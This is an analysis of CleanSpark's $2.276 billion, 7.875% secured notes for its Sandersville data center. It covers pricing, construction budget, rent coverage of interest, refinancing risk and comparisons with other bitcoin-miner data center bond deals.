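CleanSpark announced on 18 September that the borrower is a wholly owned subsidiary. The $2.276 billion of notes pay 7.875% a year and mature in 2031, according to NewsBTC's *CleanSpark Prices $2.276B Secured Notes For Sandersville Data Center* (2026), which cites the company's SEC filing. A Chinese financial news report, 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026), puts the price at 98.5 cents per dollar of face value and the yield at 8.25%. That price is a discount, although the headline calls it a premium. The price and yield are consistent, since a five-year note with a 7.875% coupon yields almost exactly 8.25% at 98.5. CleanSpark therefore raised about $2.24 billion before fees and owes $2.276 billion.

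The sale also seems to have revealed that the tenant is Meta. 东方财富网 described the notes as the first high-yield bond linked to Meta, and The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* also names Meta as the company for which CleanSpark is building. CleanSpark has not confirmed this, and the two outlets may share a source. They are probably right, though, because bond investors would have wanted to know who pays the rent, and S&P's 2025 rating of Meta, AA-minus, fits CleanSpark's description of its tenant.

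Investors placed about $10 billion of orders for the debt, more than four times the amount on sale. The orders are weak evidence of confidence in Sandersville, though. The Information reported that CleanSpark "had to offer investors big concessions", and a generous yield attracts orders. Investors also often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part.

The SEC filing and the offering document are the places to check the remaining terms:

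- **Closing.** Pricing fixes the terms of a bond sale, but the money arrives at closing, usually some days later. Baird's report in November that the project was fully funded suggests that the sale closed.
- **Rating.** "High-yield" and "junk" both mean a rating below BBB-minus, or none. A BB-plus would imply much less risk than a single B.
- **Repayment schedule.** Some notes require the borrower to repay part of the principal each year. Even 2.5% would be $57 million, which would use up most of what remains of the first year's rent after interest.
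- **Pledged assets.** Lenders to a project like this normally take the building, the lease and the shares of the subsidiary. If they also hold some of CleanSpark's bitcoin, the company has less to sell in an emergency.
- **Parent guarantee.** Without one, a failed project could cost CleanSpark the campus and the money it had put in, but lenders could not generally pursue the rest of the company. A guarantee of completion or repayment would remove much of that protection.

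### Why the notes exceed the construction estimate

CleanSpark borrowed $176 million more than the top of its cost range and $526 million more than the bottom, even though it is also putting in its own money. Interest during construction explains much of the difference. If the notes closed at the end of September 2026 and the last halls open at the end of March 2028, CleanSpark will owe 18 months of interest before the whole campus is earning rent.

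| Millions of dollars | Low cost estimate | High cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 1,750 | 2,100 |
| Interest for 18 months | 269 | 269 |
| Discount on the notes | 34 | 34 |
| Fees (assumed 1.5%) | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 2,087 | 2,437 |
| Face value of the notes | 2,276 | 2,276 |
| Difference | 189 left over | 161 short |

At the high estimate, interest and selling costs more than account for the gap, and CleanSpark's own contribution would cover the $161 million shortfall. At the low estimate, the notes alone would raise more than needed. CleanSpark can earn interest on the proceeds until it spends them, perhaps $60 million if the rate is 3.5% and it spends them at an even pace.

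This suggests that the real budget is near the top of the range. If CleanSpark added $200 million of its own, it would have $12.2 million per megawatt for construction, slightly above its published maximum. The budget may include the extra fit-out work for the tenant, an allowance for overruns or a reserve for interest, so the higher figure wouldn't prove that costs have risen. Core Scientific, another bitcoin miner that builds data centers, put part of its 2026 bond proceeds into an interest reserve (Moen, 2026, *Core Scientific (CORZ) Prices $3.3B in Senior Secured Notes*). Six months of interest on CleanSpark's notes would be $90 million.

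NewsBTC said the proceeds would pay for infrastructure at Sandersville that could serve both bitcoin mining and more demanding computing. The mention of mining is odd, since the miners are due to leave. NewsBTC's wording may be loose, but the filing should show whether CleanSpark can spend any of the money on mining.

With interest and selling costs included, the project costs about $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, the first 20 years of rent are worth $3.0 billion when the rent begins. The lease should therefore create $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion of value, plus whatever the campus is worth afterwards. At 10%, the gain shrinks to between $0.1 billion and $0.5 billion. This is still a reasonable deal for CleanSpark, but the gain is a small fraction of the lease's $6.6 billion total.

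### How well the rent covers the interest

Interest cover is income divided by interest. CleanSpark's tenant pays nearly all the running costs, so the rent is a reasonable approximation of income. The table assumes that the notes stay at their full amount and that a fifth of the campus would earn a fifth of the rent.

| Case | Rent a year | Interest cover | Left after interest |
|---|---|---|---|
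| 20-year average | $330 million | 1.8 times | $151 million |
| First year, whole campus open | $246 million | 1.4 times | $67 million |
| Fourth year, whole campus open | $269 million | 1.5 times | $90 million |
| First-year rent, a fifth of the campus missing | $197 million | 1.1 times | $18 million |
| First-year rent, two-fifths missing | $148 million | 0.8 times | $32 million short |

The cover of 1.8 times is the most favorable figure but the least relevant, because the rent does not reach its average until year 11. In the years that matter to these noteholders, cover should be about 1.4 to 1.5 times, which is adequate for a landlord with a reliable tenant and hardly any running costs.

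Until the campus is complete, the rent will cover much less of the interest. CleanSpark owes interest on all the notes from the start, about $15 million a month, but the halls will be delivered in stages. If there are five equal halls, the first would bring in about $4 million a month, and CleanSpark would need four open to cover the interest. Delivering the first hall on time, in the fourth quarter of 2027, would therefore be a good sign for construction but would not improve the company's cash position much.

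If the whole campus were three months late, CleanSpark would have to wait for about $61 million of rent while $45 million of interest accrued. Adding the two figures would overstate the shortfall, because CleanSpark would have used most of that rent to pay the interest. It would need to find $45 million elsewhere for the interest, and would go without about $16 million that it could otherwise have kept.

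If the 20-year lease term begins at delivery, the tenant would still pay the deferred rent. Receiving all the rent three months later would reduce its present value by about $57 million at an 8% discount rate. If the lease also gave the tenant one rent-free day for each day of delay, a three-month delay would mean six months of interest, or $90 million, before any rent arrived.

### Borrowing again in 2031

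A five-year note from September 2026 matures in about September 2031, when the lease will have more than 16 years left. If the campus is fully open by April 2028, CleanSpark will have collected about $0.9 billion of rent by the time the note matures and paid about $630 million of it in interest. If it put all the remaining rent toward the debt, it would still owe about $2.0 billion.

CleanSpark will therefore need new lenders, and the interest rate they charge will determine how much of the later rent reaches shareholders. The table below assumes that CleanSpark refinances the full $2.276 billion and that rent over the following year is about $273 million. The last column shows the fixed annual payment that would repay the debt by the end of the initial lease.

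| Interest rate in 2031 | Interest a year | Interest cover | Payment to clear the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $137 million | 2.0 times | $221 million |
| 7.875% | $179 million | 1.5 times | $251 million |
| 10% | $228 million | 1.2 times | $287 million |

At 6% interest, the rent pays off the construction debt with money left over. At 10%, it covers the interest but not the full payment, at least for the first couple of years. CleanSpark would then need a loan with smaller early repayments, or lenders willing to count on rent from the extension years.

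Refinancing is probably less risky than construction, because by 2031 the building would be finished and the tenant would have paid more than three years of rent. But the debt would equal 77% of the present value of the remaining rent at a discount rate of 8%, and 88% at 10%. CleanSpark would have trouble refinancing that much debt if interest rates had risen or investors had lost confidence in data centers.

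CleanSpark could also refinance early. Issuers of high-yield notes can usually repay them for a fee after about two years, which here would be late 2028, soon after the campus should open. A rate 1.5 percentage points lower would save $34 million a year. If construction goes well, the company would be wise to refinance as soon as it can rather than wait until 2031.

### Why a strong tenant did not bring a lower rate

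CleanSpark's notes pay 8.25%, far more than its AA-minus tenant would pay to borrow, but the tenant doesn't guarantee the notes, as far as CleanSpark has disclosed. The tenant has promised to pay rent for a building that CleanSpark still has to build. Blockspace reported that Cipher's Barber Lake notes paid 7.125% and were rated BB-minus, even though Amazon Web Services was one of the tenants. Moody's *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing* describes a similar case, a TeraWulf subsidiary with long leases in New York. Moody's considered the subsidiary's contracted income and the protections in its contracts, and rated it Ba2, two steps below investment grade.

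Construction risk can't be the whole explanation, because other miners with unfinished buildings borrowed for less. In June 2026 Cipher, by then renamed Cipher Digital, sold $810 million of notes for a Texas data center with a 15-year Amazon lease. *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the notes yielded 6.25%. CleanSpark paid two percentage points more three months later. At Cipher's rate, CleanSpark's interest would be about $142 million a year, and the first year's rent would cover it 1.7 times.

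Much of the difference seems to come from the market. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company rated below investment grade, was the tenant in two other deals in the same months. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Applied Digital, a data center developer, borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% in June for a CoreWeave site. In September, affiliates of the investment firm Blue Owl had to offer 9.25% on $1.1 billion of notes for a CoreWeave site in Virginia, according to 赵 in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*.

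| | Highly rated tenant | CoreWeave as tenant |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 6.25% (Cipher, for Amazon) | 7% (Applied Digital) |
| September 2026 | 8.25% (CleanSpark, reportedly for Meta) | 9.25% (Blue Owl affiliates) |

Both kinds of borrower paid about two percentage points more in September than in June. Within each month, the project with the stronger tenant paid 0.75 to 1 point less. So CleanSpark's tenant probably did save it roughly $17 million to $23 million a year, but the company sold its notes at a bad time. Four deals of different sizes are too few to establish this firmly, though the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. Investors can demand better terms when they have many bonds to choose from. By October 2026, developers and AI cloud companies had sold $37 billion of junk bonds for US data centers that year, more than four times the 2025 total, and some yields had reached double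 digits, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026).

In April, Core Scientific sold $3.3 billion of 7.75% notes, also due in 2031, at a price of 99.25, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Prices $3.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). The yield was about 7.9%, a little below CleanSpark's, even though Core Scientific went through bankruptcy earlier in the decade and its main customer is CoreWeave. But several sites in four states backed Core Scientific's debt, and the company had been delivering data halls for some time, while CleanSpark's noteholders depend on one building by a first-time developer.

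CleanSpark also borrowed more per megawatt than an Applied Digital subsidiary did for a project in North Dakota. The subsidiary raised $2.15 billion for 200 MW of critical IT load, at 6.75% interest and 98% of face value, according to its law firm, Lowenstein Sandler. That is $10.8 million of debt per megawatt, compared with $13.0 million at Sandersville.

Hut 8 is the strongest unfavorable comparison for CleanSpark. On 9 June, Hut 8 (2026) announced that it had closed a sale of $4.25 billion of investment-grade notes for Beacon Point, which was also unfinished and had a highly rated tenant. Hut 8's first-year rent on that lease is about 12.4% of the debt, against 10.8% for CleanSpark, so its lenders have a somewhat larger margin. They are also protected by a take-or-pay lease, which CleanSpark has not said it has. CleanSpark's junk notes are mild evidence that its lease, or the contractor's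 guarantees, reassured lenders less, though it may also have chosen them because they were quicker to arrange or easier to repay early.

Bitcoin miners are still borrowing, even at these rates. TeraWulf was preparing to sell $5 billion of high-yield bonds for data centers in Kentucky, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The yield on that sale should show whether September was an unusually bad month.

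### What CleanSpark can fall back on

CleanSpark said in August that it had fully funded the "anticipated equity portion" of the project, meaning the share it pays with its own money, but it didn't give the amount. An overrun would require more than the company had planned to contribute. The balance sheet for 30 June gives only a rough indication of what it had spent by then. Other long-term assets, a category that could include equipment deposits, had grown by $74 million in nine months. If all of that went to Sandersville, it was about 4% of the construction cost, though CleanSpark may have paid much more after signing the lease in July.

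Bitcoin mining can't cover much of an overrun. In the June quarter, CleanSpark's revenue of $138.0 million was almost equal to the direct costs of mining plus payroll, professional fees and office expenses. Some of that payroll was paid in shares, which uses no cash, so the company had about $14 million left before buying equipment. Quarterly revenue then fell to $120.9 million, Baird reported. With the June quarter's costs, that would leave a small deficit. Vecchiarelli's plan for mining to supply the cash while data centers grow looks too optimistic at these bitcoin prices.

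The $987 million loss for the year was mostly a markdown of bitcoin. CleanSpark had lost $997 million in the first nine months, so it made a small profit in the last quarter, when the price recovered. The price has since fallen again, and between the end of September and 24 November the company's bitcoin lost about $320 million of value, almost twice a year's interest on the notes.

At the November bitcoin price, CleanSpark's September holdings of cash and bitcoin come to about $1.0 billion, a substantial cushion for construction. A 10% overrun would cost at most $210 million, and a three-month delay would add $45 million of interest. Even with bitcoin at $40,000, CleanSpark would have about $750 million, enough for both. However, lenders already hold some of the bitcoin as collateral, and the company has to pay for any new site it develops. The $400 million it could borrow against its bitcoin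 shouldn't be added to these totals, because they already include the bitcoin that would secure the loan.

The larger problem is that CleanSpark was already in debt when it sold the notes. It owes $650 million on convertible notes sold in December 2024 and due in 2030, and $1.15 billion on others sold in November 2025 and due in 2032 (CleanSpark, 2025). Holders can exchange these notes for shares if the share price rises far enough, and otherwise the company has to repay them. Neither issue pays interest, which is why CleanSpark's total interest expense in the June quarter was only $2 million. The Sandersville notes will add about $45 million a quarter, although accounting rules let the company count some of that as part of the building's cost during construction.

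CleanSpark also spent about $608 million buying back its own shares, mostly alongside the two convertible sales. That is a third of what those sales raised, and the money would have been very useful in Georgia. If the share price stays too low for holders to convert, CleanSpark will have to repay or refinance about $4.1 billion of principal between 2030 and 2032. The first $650 million falls due the year before the Sandersville notes, so CleanSpark may have to draw on its cushion just before it asks new lenders for more than $2 billion.
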